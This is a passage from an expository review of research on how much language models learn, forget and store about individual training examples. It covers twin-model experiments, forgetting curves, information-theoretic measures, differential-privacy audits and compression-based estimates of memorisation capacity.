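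They measured how much better the new model predicted each inserted document than the twin did, then subtracted the same difference for the document's partner. The subtraction was essential because training on other scientific papers improved the new model's predictions of papers that neither model had trained on by 0.042 nats per token, more than the 0.023 that inserting a paper added for that paper itself.

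The average effect at the end of the stage was 0.0221 nats per token, or about 32 bits for a 1,000-token document, across 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. Speck and Shepard had a good chance of detecting only larger effects at the end of their runs, so a similar effect could have remained in their models undetected.

Much of the effect had still faded. Documents from the first 4,000 of the 23,852 steps kept 21% of their highest measured effect. The true figure is probably lower, because the first saved copy of the model came 495 steps after an insertion on average, and some forgetting had already happened by then. The effect left at the end of mid-training was fairly durable, with 89% of the average remaining after Banaei and colleagues put both models through the official fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

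Individual documents were hard to identify, as in Hayes and colleagues' attacks. With the twin for comparison and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the main test identified 3.8% of the inserted documents, and a more refined test identified 8.8%. But 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on one document from each pair.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) measured forgetting over a longer stretch of pretraining. They retrained OLMo 2 1B for 100,000 steps and ran ten separate experiments in the same run, so they didn't have to train a model for each. In one experiment, they replaced a whole batch at each tenth of the run and compared the retrained model's loss on that batch with the loss of the official model, which never trained on it. The retrained model's loss reached its minimum about 25 steps after the batch, a delay probably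 caused by momentum, and then climbed back to the official model's level.

This looks like more complete forgetting than Banaei and colleagues found. The learning rate may explain some of the difference, because Banaei and colleagues' fell towards zero throughout their stage, whereas Bordt and Pawelczyk's final decay took up only the last 10,000 steps.

### Measuring memory without a twin

Most models have no twin, but text that the model never trained on can serve as a comparison. Suppose the loss on a batch falls from 2.90 to 2.84 nats per token between a saved copy of the model from just before the batch and a later one. Some of that fall may be general progress. If the loss on held-out text fell from 2.95 to 2.93 over the same period, we can subtract that progress:

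| | Loss before | Loss after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch used in training | 2.90 | 2.84 | −0.06 |
| Held-out text | 2.95 | 2.93 | −0.02 |
| Difference | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.04 |

The estimated effect of training on the batch is 0.04 nats. Comparing only the later losses would give 0.09, because the batch was easier than the held-out text from the start. The 0.04 estimate uses a method economists call difference-in-differences. It assumes that the loss on the batch would have changed as much as the loss on the held-out text if the model had not trained on the batch, and that the batch has no effect before the model trains on it.

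Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, applied it to Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Pythia's developers saved each model every 1,000 steps. Lesci and colleagues sampled about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones, and tracked the log-likelihood of both throughout training. Their estimates describe the average effect on sequences from the same part of training, not on any single sequence. They apply to a particular model, whereas memorisation scores are averages over many training runs.

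Larger models learned more from each sequence and kept more of it. On average, the remaining effect of a sequence levelled off about 25,000 steps after the model saw it. In the smallest model, no lasting effect was statistically significant. In all the models, many groups of sequences no longer had a significant effect at the end of the first pass through the data. The pattern over training in the 410-million-weight model predicted the pattern in the 12-billion-weight model fairly well (a correlation of 0.80), but the pattern in the smallest model predicted it poorly (0.24).

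Lesci and colleagues had copies of the model saved only every 1,000 steps, so they could not measure the period when forgetting is fastest. Their measure of "instantaneous memorisation" covers sequences from anywhere in the preceding 1,000 steps. Bordt and Pawelczyk's curves suggest that the effect of seeing a sequence may already be well past its peak by the time it is measured.

### How injected facts fade

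Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked forgetting step by step in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed the pretraining of earlier OLMo models and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or in paraphrase. After every step, they measured the log-probability of a short phrase that completed a test sentence. The test sentence came straight from the passage, paraphrased it, or required combining several of its statements.

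The log-probability jumped after each appearance and then fell again. It rose most for sentences from the passage, less for paraphrases and least for combinations of statements. A model could start to learn a fact from one exposure, but it had to accumulate many such gains before it was likely to produce the fact.

Chang and colleagues defined the share retained t steps after the peak as

R(t) = (log-probability at t − log-probability before the first exposure) / (log-probability at the peak − log-probability before the first exposure).

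After the last of the ten exposures, the amount the model retained fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of t, the number of training steps. The model therefore loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000, so forgetting is fast at first and then slows. The paper calls this a power law, though the fitted curve is logarithmic.

Because a logarithmic curve eventually reaches zero, Chang and colleagues propose a "learnability threshold", a gap between appearances of a fact so long that each gain disappears before the next appearance. The model would then never learn the fact, however long the training, which could explain why language models are unreliable on rare facts. But the proposal depends on extending the curve beyond the measured steps, and the levelling-off that Lesci and colleagues found suggests that the decline may stop short of zero. R(t) also compares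 the model only with an earlier version of the same model, so it can't separate memory of the passage from other changes during training.

### Recognition lasts longer than recall

How long a memory seems to last also depends on how we test for it. Orhan (2023) borrowed two tests from psychology in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*. In the recognition test, the model passes if its loss is lower on a sentence it trained on than on a new one. In the recall test, it gets the first half of a sentence it trained on and has to produce the rest.

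Orhan trained 19 models, with 125 million to 13 billion weights, on 600 sentences from recent blog posts. After one exposure, almost all the models could distinguish the sentences they had seen from new ones with very high accuracy, even when the new sentence differed from the original by one synonym. Recall was far from perfect after one exposure, but most models recalled ordinary sentences almost perfectly after three. These conditions were much more favourable to memory than pretraining, because Orhan chose the learning rate and batch size to maximise it, and the models trained on nothing else in between.

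To test retention, Orhan showed GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the sentences three times and then continued training it on news text. Recall dropped sharply within about ten steps and then declined slowly. After 100,000 steps it was still above chance for ordinary sentences, and the model could complete some of them almost perfectly. For random words and random characters, recall fell to chance after about ten steps. But the model could still distinguish random word sequences it had trained on from new ones, so some trace of them remained after recall failed. Orhan did not run the retention test after a single exposure.

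*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found a similar gap for facts. After a model learned one fact and then ten more, it sometimes could no longer answer any test question about the first fact, yet still gave a statement of that fact a higher probability than before it had learned it.

A more specialised test may detect a trace that an ordinary one misses. In another of their ten experiments, Bordt and Pawelczyk added random noise to the numerical representation of some training texts, then later checked whether each text's gradient still aligned with the noise added to it. This method detected texts that had appeared only once, whereas a standard test based on the loss did not detect ordinary texts seen once.

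### What slows forgetting?

Repetition increases how much a model learns from a text, but it doesn't clearly slow the forgetting. When Banaei and colleagues inserted papers up to 32 times, the final effect was almost proportional to the number of copies, and between four and eight exposures were enough to identify most papers individually. In Chang and colleagues' tests, word-for-word copies produced bigger gains than paraphrases, but the model also lost a larger share of those gains for the same increase in log t. For the 7-billion-weight model partway through pretraining, the decay constant, which measures how steep this loss is, was 0.25 for copies and 0.21 for paraphrases when the test sentence came from the passage. About a thousand steps after the last exposure, the remaining gains were similar for both methods.

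Bordt and Pawelczyk also inserted answers to benchmark questions early in the run, then trained on other text for the last five sevenths of it. The effect of 144 copies was still detectable at the end, but those of 12 and 36 were not. (Four copies appeared to have an effect too, which they put down to differences between the groups of questions.)

There is little direct evidence on spacing. Chang and colleagues inserted their repeated passages only at intervals of 100 steps, so their threshold is a prediction about longer gaps that they did not test. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens and inserted texts up to 256 times. Models trained on the larger collection memorised a text less well from the same number of copies. Copies are further apart in the larger collection, but it also contains more other text,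 and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

Chang and colleagues found that a model with 7 billion weights learned more from each exposure than one with 1 billion, while further pretraining of the same model made no clear difference. Lesci and colleagues found that larger Pythia models also keep more of what they learn.

Larger batches also seem to slow forgetting. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, each passage produced a bigger immediate gain, presumably because it made up a larger share of the batch. But the model forgot faster, and they expected the gain to disappear after dozens of times fewer tokens.

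Timing matters mainly because of the learning rate, which affects both how much an example changes the model and how much later examples overwrite that change. An example seen early in a run, when the learning rate is high, has a strong initial effect, but thousands of large steps then follow. An example near the end has a smaller effect, but less of it is overwritten. In Pythia, the latest sequences left the strongest traces at the end of the first pass. In Wei and colleagues' models, texts that stopped appearing partway through training could fade, so they recommend placing sensitive data early. Banaei and colleagues found that the final effect depended only weakly on when a document had appeared, perhaps because later documents' smaller initial effect and reduced overwriting roughly cancelled out as the learning rate fell to zero.

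The number of later steps is therefore a poor measure of how much opportunity a model has had to forget. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), which trains a model to produce the address of a web page that answers a query, adds up the learning rates of all the later steps. Some query–page pairs appeared once and were followed by about 5,900 steps, but the learning rates of those steps added up to only about 0.30. The model still ranked the right page first for 88.2% of these pairs, about as often as for pairs it had seen more recently. The learning rates after Speck and Shepard's passage add up to about 3.1. The two sums are not strictly comparable, because the models and batches differ, but they suggest that Speck and Shepard chose a hard case for retention.

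Retention also depends on what the model trains on afterwards. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, the later facts came either as one statement repeated many times or as varied examples. Using varied examples instead of repeated statements raised retention of the original fact by 37.6 percentage points, to about 46%. How the model had learned the original fact made much less difference. When the later facts came as varied examples, retention was 47.8% for one method and 44.2% for the other.

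## How much information about one example reaches the weights and the predictions?

Information theory can measure how much a model retains about an example without relying on a particular memory test. The measure compares the distribution of models that training could produce if the example is included with the distribution if it is left out, and expresses the difference in bits or nats. Privacy researchers use a closely related measure to limit in advance how much any example can affect a model.

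### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Entropy is the average surprise of a random quantity X:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict.

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces the entropy of another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X given Y).

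Suppose an example's label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a test of the trained weights gives the right label nine times in ten, whichever label it is. The label has 1 bit of entropy before the test and 0.47 bits after it, so the test provides 0.53 bits of information.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measured the shift in belief about the coin, compares two distributions p and q of the same quantity:

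KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)).

The divergence of p from q is the average extra surprise for someone who predicts with q when the outcomes come from p. The order matters: the divergence of the bent coin from a fair one is 0.53 bits, while that of the fair coin from the bent one is 0.74 bits. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and infinite if an outcome has positive probability under p but zero probability under q.

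### Information in the weights

Harutyunyan and colleagues start with the unique information in an example z, which is what the trained weights reveal about z to someone who already knows all the other examples. Let p(w | S) be the distribution of weights after training on the dataset S, and let r(w) be the average distribution if a random draw from the population replaced z. Then

unique information = KL(p(w | S) ‖ r(w)).

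Calculating r would require retraining with many replacements for z, but there is a simpler upper bound. For any distribution q that does not depend on z,

log(p/r) = log(p/q) − log(r/q).

Now average both sides over training runs and over all the examples that could have taken the place of z. The left side becomes the average unique information, and the right side becomes the average of KL(p ‖ q) minus KL(r ‖ q). Since a divergence is never negative, the average unique information is at most the average of KL(p ‖ q). Choosing the distribution of weights after training without z as q gives the sample information of z:

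sample information = KL(p(w | S) ‖ p(w | S without z)).

In a small linear regression with 80 data points, the unique information was about 1.3 and the bound was about 3.0. The bound holds on average but can fail for a single example. If training with z gives the same weights as training without it, z's sample information is zero, but those weights may still rule out other examples that could have been in its place.

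This measure is infinite for an ordinary training run. With a fixed seed, each distribution puts all its probability on a single point. If the two points differ, q gives zero probability to the only outcome possible under p, so even a change of one billionth in one weight would count as infinite information. Speck and Shepard's replaced rows would all score infinity, even though the models' behaviour hardly changed. Using several seeds does not generally help, because they can produce only a finite number of weight settings.

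### Adding noise to the weights

Harutyunyan and colleagues solve this problem by adding Gaussian noise to the final weights, for the purposes of the calculation only. The noise has a covariance Σ, a matrix that gives its variance for each weight and the correlations between weights. The two distributions now overlap, and for deterministic training the divergence is

½ (w − w′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − w′),

where w and w′ are the weights from training with and without the example.

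The derivation is short for one weight with noise variance σ². If the example shifts the weight by Δ, a noisy value that is ξ above the new weight is ξ + Δ above the old one. The log ratio of the two Gaussian densities at that value is ((ξ + Δ)² − ξ²)/(2σ²). Since ξ is zero on average, the log ratio averages Δ²/(2σ²).

Suppose an example shifts one weight by 0.3. With a noise variance of 0.01, its sample information is 0.09/0.02 = 4.5 nats, or 6.5 bits. With a variance of 0.04, it is 1.1 nats, or 1.6 bits. Only the noise variance differs between the two cases, so the number of bits means little unless we also know that variance.

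If every weight gets the same noise, changing the variance rescales all the scores equally and leaves their ranking unchanged, but giving different weights different amounts of noise can change the ranking. One natural choice is the noise that training produces. With a constant learning rate, random batches keep the weights moving around the minimum of the loss, and the weights spread further when the learning rate is high, the batches are small or the loss is flat. Harutyunyan and colleagues show that using this spread as Σ gives the sample information for an idealised, continuous version of training, provided removing the example does not change the spread.

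### Information in the predictions

Because weights can change with little effect on predictions, Harutyunyan and colleagues also define a functional version, which adds noise of variance σ² to the model's outputs instead of its weights:

functional sample information = (1/2σ²) × average of ‖f(x; w) − f(x; w′)‖² over new inputs x,

where f(x; w) is the output for input x with weights w. For small changes in the weights, this is approximately

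(1/2σ²) (w − w′)ᵀ F (w − w′).

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. Each entry is the average, over new inputs, of the product of the output's derivatives with respect to two weights. The functional version is therefore roughly the weight version with noise covariance σ²F⁻¹, which adds the most noise to the weights that affect the outputs least.

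Suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁² averages 1 over new inputs, x₂² averages 0.01 and x₁x₂ averages zero. An example shifts each weight by 0.3. With a noise variance of 0.01, the weight version gives 4.5 nats for each weight, or 9 in total. The functional version gives 4.5 nats for the first weight but only 0.045 for the second, because the second weight barely affects the predictions.

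The formula squares the change in each prediction, so a change that makes predictions worse counts as much as one that improves them. A high score means that the example changed the model's predictions, whether or not they became more accurate.

### Estimating the information without retraining

Both versions require w′, which normally means retraining the model without the example. Harutyunyan and colleagues avoid this by replacing the network with a linearised one:

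f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀),

where w₀ are the starting weights and ∇f is the gradient of the output. The linearised network's outputs are linear in its weights, although they can still be highly nonlinear in its inputs. If the loss is the squared error, there is an exact formula for the effect of training. With small steps, the errors on the training examples after t steps are

e^(−ηKt) × the initial errors,

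where η is the learning rate and K is the matrix of dot products between the output gradients of every pair of training examples. This is the K from Ren and Sutherland's decomposition of a training step, except that here it never changes. With a single example, K = 5 and η = 0.01, the error falls to 37% of its initial value after 20 steps.

A similar formula gives the predictions on new inputs. Removing a training example deletes its row and column from K, and the solution can then be updated without training any network.

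Harutyunyan and colleagues tested these estimates on two image tasks with 1,000 training examples each, by retraining the networks without individual examples. The table shows how well the estimated sizes of the changes correlated with the actual ones, and includes influence functions for comparison.

| Network | Weights, linearised | Predictions, linearised | Predictions, influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|
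| Wide network, digits | 0.987 | 0.993 | 0.920 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 0.193 | 0.033 | 0.647 |
| The same network, pretrained on letters | 0.870 | 0.875 | 0.770 |
| Pretrained ResNet-18, cats and dogs | 0.895 | 0.877 | 0.530 |
| Pretrained ResNet-50, cats and dogs | 0.968 | 0.895 | 0.715 |

The estimates were good for wide or pretrained networks, where the linear approximation around the starting weights is more accurate, but nearly useless for the small convolutional network trained from scratch. Penalizing movement away from the starting weights helped in most cases, but it lowered the ResNet-50 correlation for predictions from 0.895 to 0.519. The method was about 30 times faster than influence functions in these tests, but its computation grows with the cube of the number of training examples.

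### Which examples carry the most information?

Functional sample information was low for typical images and high for unusual ones. In a digit-recognition task with 500 images from MNIST and 500 from SVHN, the more varied SVHN images scored much higher. In another test, the network had to distinguish deer from pets, which consisted of 4,000 dogs and only 200 cats. The cats scored higher on average than the dogs, although both were labeled as pets. When Harutyunyan and colleagues mislabeled 10% of the examples in three tasks, those examples also scored higher on average.

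Redundant examples score near zero, as they do in leave-one-out retraining, so low scores don't mean that we can remove a whole group of similar examples. When Harutyunyan and colleagues removed the least informative images from a task of distinguishing 4s from 9s, accuracy stayed much higher if they recalculated the scores after every 5% they removed. Once they had removed more than 80% of the images, however, keeping the least informative ones, which were mostly typical digits, worked better than keeping the most informative ones, which included outliers.

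The scores also depend on the model. For 1,000 images of cats and dogs, the scores from two different pretrained architectures had a correlation of about 0.45. When only the random starting weights of the last layer changed, the correlation was 0.36.

### Other ways to choose the noise

Kaiser, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *Laplace Sample Information*, take the noise from the curvature of the loss. They retrain the model without the example and approximate the distribution of weights around each solution by a Gaussian whose covariance is the inverse Hessian of the total training loss. For one weight, if v and v′ are the variances with and without the example, the divergence is

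½ [v/v′ − 1 + Δ²/v′ + ln(v′/v)].

The one-weight model from the section on influence functions shows how this differs from fixed noise. That model predicts y as wx, and the variance of its weight is 1 divided by the sum of x² over the training examples. With all four examples, the variance is 1/10.

| Example removed | Change in the weight | Fixed noise, variance 0.1 | Laplace version |
|---|---|---|---|
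| (1, 4) | −0.222 | 0.247 nats | 0.225 nats |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.003 nats |
| (2, 3) | +0.333 | 0.556 nats | 0.389 nats |
| (2, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0.055 nats |

The example (2, 4) doesn't change the weight, because the other three examples already give w = 2. But it reduces the weight's variance from 1/6 to 1/10, and the Laplace version counts this added certainty as information.

To save computation, Kaiser and colleagues mostly used a small network that takes its inputs from a frozen, pretrained one. On 400 CIFAR-10 images, the small network's ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with a full convolutional network's. Their scores correlated only weakly with Harutyunyan and colleagues' measure. Kaiser and colleagues attribute this to linearisation errors, but the difference in noise between the two measures could also explain some of the disagreement.

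Unusual and mislabelled images again scored high. Mistakes by human labellers raised the scores less than random wrong labels did, probably because people tend to choose a plausible wrong label. When Kaiser and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into thirds by score, the small network did best on new images after training on the middle third.

Ye, Borovykh and colleagues (2023), in *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning*, use the randomness of the predictions themselves by modeling a network as a Gaussian process, in which the predictions on any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. This gives formulas for the distributions of predictions with and without an example, and for the divergence between them on any chosen input. In one comparison, retraining thousands of small networks took 100 hours of processor time, while the formulas took 40 minutes. A version that compares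 average predictions matched the effects of retraining better than influence functions or TracIn did.

In image experiments, Ye and colleagues found that a model's predictions revealed the most about an example when the input was the example itself. Predictions on other inputs added almost nothing. The researchers could also use the predictions to reconstruct images that closely resembled the missing training example.

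### Differential privacy sets a limit in advance

The measures so far describe an example's effect after training. Differential privacy instead guarantees a limit before training starts. A training procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example and any set O of possible results,

P(result in O after training on S) ≤ e^ε × P(result in O after training on S′).

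With ε = 1, including an example can make any result at most 2.72 times as probable. In general, the natural logarithm of the ratio between a result's probabilities with and without the example never exceeds ε. The KL divergence is an average of such logarithms, so it cannot exceed ε nats either. Both limits hold for every possible example, however unusual.

*Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (Cuff and Yu, 2016) proves a tighter limit, which simplifies to ε × tanh(ε/2). This is 0.46 nats for ε = 1 and almost exactly 8 nats for ε = 8. The paper also shows that the guarantee limits the mutual information between one record and the result, given all the other records. The guarantee does not limit what the result reveals about a person through other people's records, such as those of relatives.

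Most guarantees for neural networks are weaker because they add a small number δ to the right side of the inequality. A procedure that publishes one person's record with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies this definition even with ε = 0. Its divergence is infinite because the record could never have appeared without that person in the data. Engineers therefore choose a very small δ, but the guarantee alone no longer implies the limit of ε nats.

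The usual method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient to a maximum length C and adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the gradients. Suppose every training step uses the whole dataset and the noise has standard deviation s for each weight. An example whose clipped gradient has length g shifts the sum by g, so by the earlier formula the step reveals at most g²/(2s²) nats about it. With C = 1 and s = 10, the limit for any example is C²/(2s²) = 0.005 nats per step, or 0.5 nats over 100 steps. For an example whose gradient always has length 0.2, the limit over the same 100 steps is 0.02 nats. Training on random batches lowers these limits.

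DP-SGD adds noise during training, so this noise does hide the example, unlike the noise in Harutyunyan and colleagues' calculation. When Kaiser and colleagues applied their measure to DP-SGD, stronger clipping lowered the scores and made them more equal, but adding noise had no visible effect. This is probably because their calculation takes its noise from the curvature instead of the training procedure, so it doesn't measure the protection that the training noise provides.

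### Limits for individual examples

The guarantee must cover an example whose gradient reaches the maximum length at every step, but most gradients are shorter. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yu, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) uses the gradient lengths from a training run to calculate a separate ε for each example.

| Dataset | Median ε | 90th percentile | Share of examples at the worst-case limit |
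|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.431 | 1.682 | about 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.730 | 7.815 | about 35% |

For CIFAR-10, the individual ε values ranged from 1.0 to 7.8. Examples with a higher loss at the end of training had a higher ε, with correlations above 0.9 between ε and the logarithm of the loss. The average ε was 44% higher for cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, than for automobiles, the class with the highest. So the guarantee is weakest for mostly the same kinds of examples that carry the most unique information. *Gradients Look Alike* (2023) also finds that most examples are better protected than the general guarantee implies, especially those the model classifies correctly.

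These individual values depend on the private data, so publishing them could reveal information about it. *Have it your way* (2023) instead lets engineers assign each example its own limit before training.

*Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information* (Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten, 2021) measures how precisely someone could reconstruct an example from the trained weights. It uses the Fisher information that the weights carry about the data, rather than the Fisher information that the data carry about the weights. If this measure of leakage is η, any unbiased estimate of a value in the example has a standard deviation of at least 1/η.

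In the one-weight model, raising the label of (2, 3) by 1 would raise the trained weight by 2/10 = 0.2. If the engineer publishes the weight with noise of standard deviation 0.1, then η for that label is 0.2/0.1 = 2. Someone who knew everything else in the dataset could therefore estimate the label with a standard deviation of 0.5, and no unbiased estimator could have a smaller one.

### How much do private models actually leak?

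Researchers audit privacy guarantees by adding a random subset of special examples, called canaries, to the training data and then trying to tell from the model which ones they added. The accuracy of their guesses gives a lower bound on ε. For image models trained from scratch, *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports lower bounds of about 0.39 under a guarantee of ε = 8 and 0.10 under a guarantee of ε = 1, even with canaries designed to be easy to detect.

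A better attack might detect more, so this doesn't prove that the guarantees are far too cautious. According to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), audits can come within 30% of the guaranteed ε in many settings, including one where the attacker can choose a canary's gradients. A guarantee of ε = 8 allows some results to become about 3,000 times as likely, so it would offer little protection in the worst case.

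The largest test of a strong guarantee on a language model is Google's VaultGemma, which has a billion weights. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If δ were zero, including a sequence could multiply the average probability of generating it by at most 7.4, a gain of 2.9 bits. For comparison, including a 1,000-token document in Banaei and colleagues' experiment, which used no such protection, gained about 32 bits. (For long texts, even this tiny δ allows a larger gain, because their probabilities are far smaller still.)

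The developers gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had reproduced some. However, the privacy guarantee applies separately to each copy of a repeated sequence, and a document could appear up to seven times in the data. With seven copies, the limit on ε for the whole text would be 14.

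This protection seems to have considerably reduced VaultGemma's knowledge. The model scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, which is about the same size. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also compares the factual accuracy of the two models' writing. VaultGemma's average score was 43% on AI topics and 40% on science, compared with 52% and 50% for Gemma 3. Differential privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the older training data and methods of Gemma 2.

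## How much of one text does a finished model store?

We can also use compression to measure how much of a text a finished model stores, which doesn't require a twin run. We compress the text with the model and count the bits this saves compared with another model. The same method can measure how much a model can store in total, and so how much of an average text it could keep.

### Prediction as compression

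A model that predicts text well can also compress it. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual first token, divides that part among the possible second tokens in the same way, and repeats this for each later token. The width of the final interval equals the probability p of the whole text, and naming a number inside it takes about −log₂ p binary digits. Anyone with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text from that number. The length of the compressed text, called its code length, is therefore about equal to the text's total surprise in bits.

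Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, turn this into a measure of storage:

unintended memorisation = code length under a reference model − code length when the trained model is also available.

The reference model represents general knowledge of this kind of data, so the difference is what the trained model knows about this text in particular. When both models are available, the code uses whichever gives the text the higher probability. The measure therefore can't be negative, and is zero if the reference model predicts the text better.

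Here is a calculation for one sentence, with invented probabilities:

| Token | Reference model | Bits | Trained model | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 | 1/8 | 3 |
| ferry | 1/1,024 | 10 | 1/512 | 9 |
| leaves | 1/8 | 3 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Tarnholm | 1/65,536 | 16 | 1/256 | 8 |
| at | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 6.40 | 1/512 | 9 | 1/16 | 4 |
| Whole sentence | | 42 | | 28 |

The unintended memorisation is 42 − 28 = 14 bits, nearly all of it from the name of the harbour and the time. The trained model gives the sentence about 16,000 times the probability that the reference model does, but would still produce it only about once in 270 million attempts.

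### The answer depends on the reference model

The trained model's code length of 28 bits is a fact about that model, but the 42 bits depend on which reference we chose. Other references would give other answers for the same sentence:

| Reference | Code length | Unintended memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for each of 2,048 tokens | 66 bits | 38 bits |
| A small model of general text | 50 bits | 22 bits |
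| The reference model above | 42 bits | 14 bits |
| A larger model that knows many ferry timetables | 30 bits | 2 bits |
| A model that has memorised this sentence | 20 bits | 0 bits |

Measured memorisation is too high if the reference model is weak, because it then includes ordinary knowledge of English, and too low if the reference model has itself memorised the text. For real text, Morris and colleagues used a reference model the same size as the trained one but trained on their whole text collection. They also tried using whichever model compressed the text best, which could be much larger.

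Unintended memorisation measures how much of a text the finished model stores, whatever the source, whereas retraining measures what one example changed. If a notice appears on a hundred web pages, each copy might have a memorisation score near zero even though the finished model saves hundreds of bits on the notice. Measuring unintended memorisation takes only one pass of the text through each of two existing models, without retraining or averaging over seeds. But it doesn't show whether the model learned the text from a particular page, a near-copy or quotations elsewhere.

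### Filling a model with random text

Using random text avoids the problem of choosing a reference. Morris and colleagues generated strings of 64 tokens, drawing each token with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704. No model can encode an unseen string in fewer bits on average, and one string contains no information about another. If a trained model encodes a training string in 500 bits, it must have stored 204 bits about that string.

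They trained GPT-style models from random starting weights on sets of strings of different sizes, for a million steps each, and added up the bits saved on all the strings. The total grew with the dataset at first and then levelled off. The table shows an idealised version for a model with a million weights that can hold 3.6 million bits:

| Training strings | Bits in the data | Bits stored | Average per string |
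|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 million | 0.7 million | 704 |
| 5,000 | 3.5 million | 3.5 million | 704 |
| 20,000 | 14.1 million | 3.6 million | 180 |
| 100,000 | 70.4 million | 3.6 million | 36 |

The level of the plateau is the model's capacity, which was roughly proportional to the number of weights. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per weight for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for those trained with 32-bit numbers. Morris and colleagues summarise this as about 3.6. Doubling the precision of the weights raised capacity by only 9%, so most of the extra bits stored nothing about the training data. These figures are lower bounds, since a model trained with a different procedure might store more.

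A model can save bits on real text by learning the language as well as by storing particular passages. *How much can language models memorize?*, the later conference version of the paper, reports that models memorise until their capacity is full. As the dataset grows beyond that point, unintended memorisation falls and the models begin to generalise.

### Why other experiments find fewer bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity for facts instead of strings and found that models can store about 2 bits per parameter. They generated biographies of fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender. These details carry about 48 bits per person, excluding the name. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the surprisal of the names and details, not of the words around them.

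The lower figure has at least two likely causes. The count leaves out the capacity used to store the wording of the biographies, and the result depends on the amount of training. The models stored 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. The facts were also stored in a more useful form than random strings, since the models could answer questions about them after fine-tuning.

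Other text in the training data can reduce this capacity further. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as without the junk. When every useful passage began with a special token, much like a website's name, they stored half as much as without the junk, apparently because they could learn which kind of text was worth storing.

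Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-string test for a common kind of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. The adapter adds to a large weight matrix the product of two thin matrices, whose shared inner dimension is called the rank. Tan and colleagues trained adapters of several sizes on a small language model with 2.2 million weights:

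| What they trained | Trainable weights | Bits per trainable weight, 16,000 steps | 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |
| Rank-16 adapter, all layers | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| Rank-5 adapter, multilayer perceptrons only | 38,000 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
| Rank-1 adapter, all layers | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.39 |
| Rank-8 adapter, attention only | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 |

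The figure for the whole model is close to Morris and colleagues' 3.83 bits. Adapters stored less per weight because they can change the output only through a frozen network. They also started at a disadvantage because the frozen model had learned the patterns of English. It needed 1,165 bits on average to encode a random string, and an adapter had to remove the extra 461 bits before any saving counted.

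The frozen network doesn't need to have learned anything useful, however. On a network with random weights, a rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per weight, because the network's output scores were too small to make any token very likely. When Tan and colleagues added one trainable number to scale those scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per weight, more than on the network that had learned English.

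*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports only 0.785 bits per parameter for small models of a similar type. The models stored random labels for short inputs, so each example required only one prediction of a few bits. A few bits per parameter is therefore a good rough guide to capacity, but the exact number depends on the task, the architecture and the length of training.

These figures all measure capacity, which is how much a model can hold after a great deal of repetition, not how much it learns from a single exposure. In one of Tan and colleagues' tests, a rank-16 adapter trained on 4,096 strings for 128,000 steps in batches of 512, so it trained on each string about 16,000 times.

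### The budget for an average token

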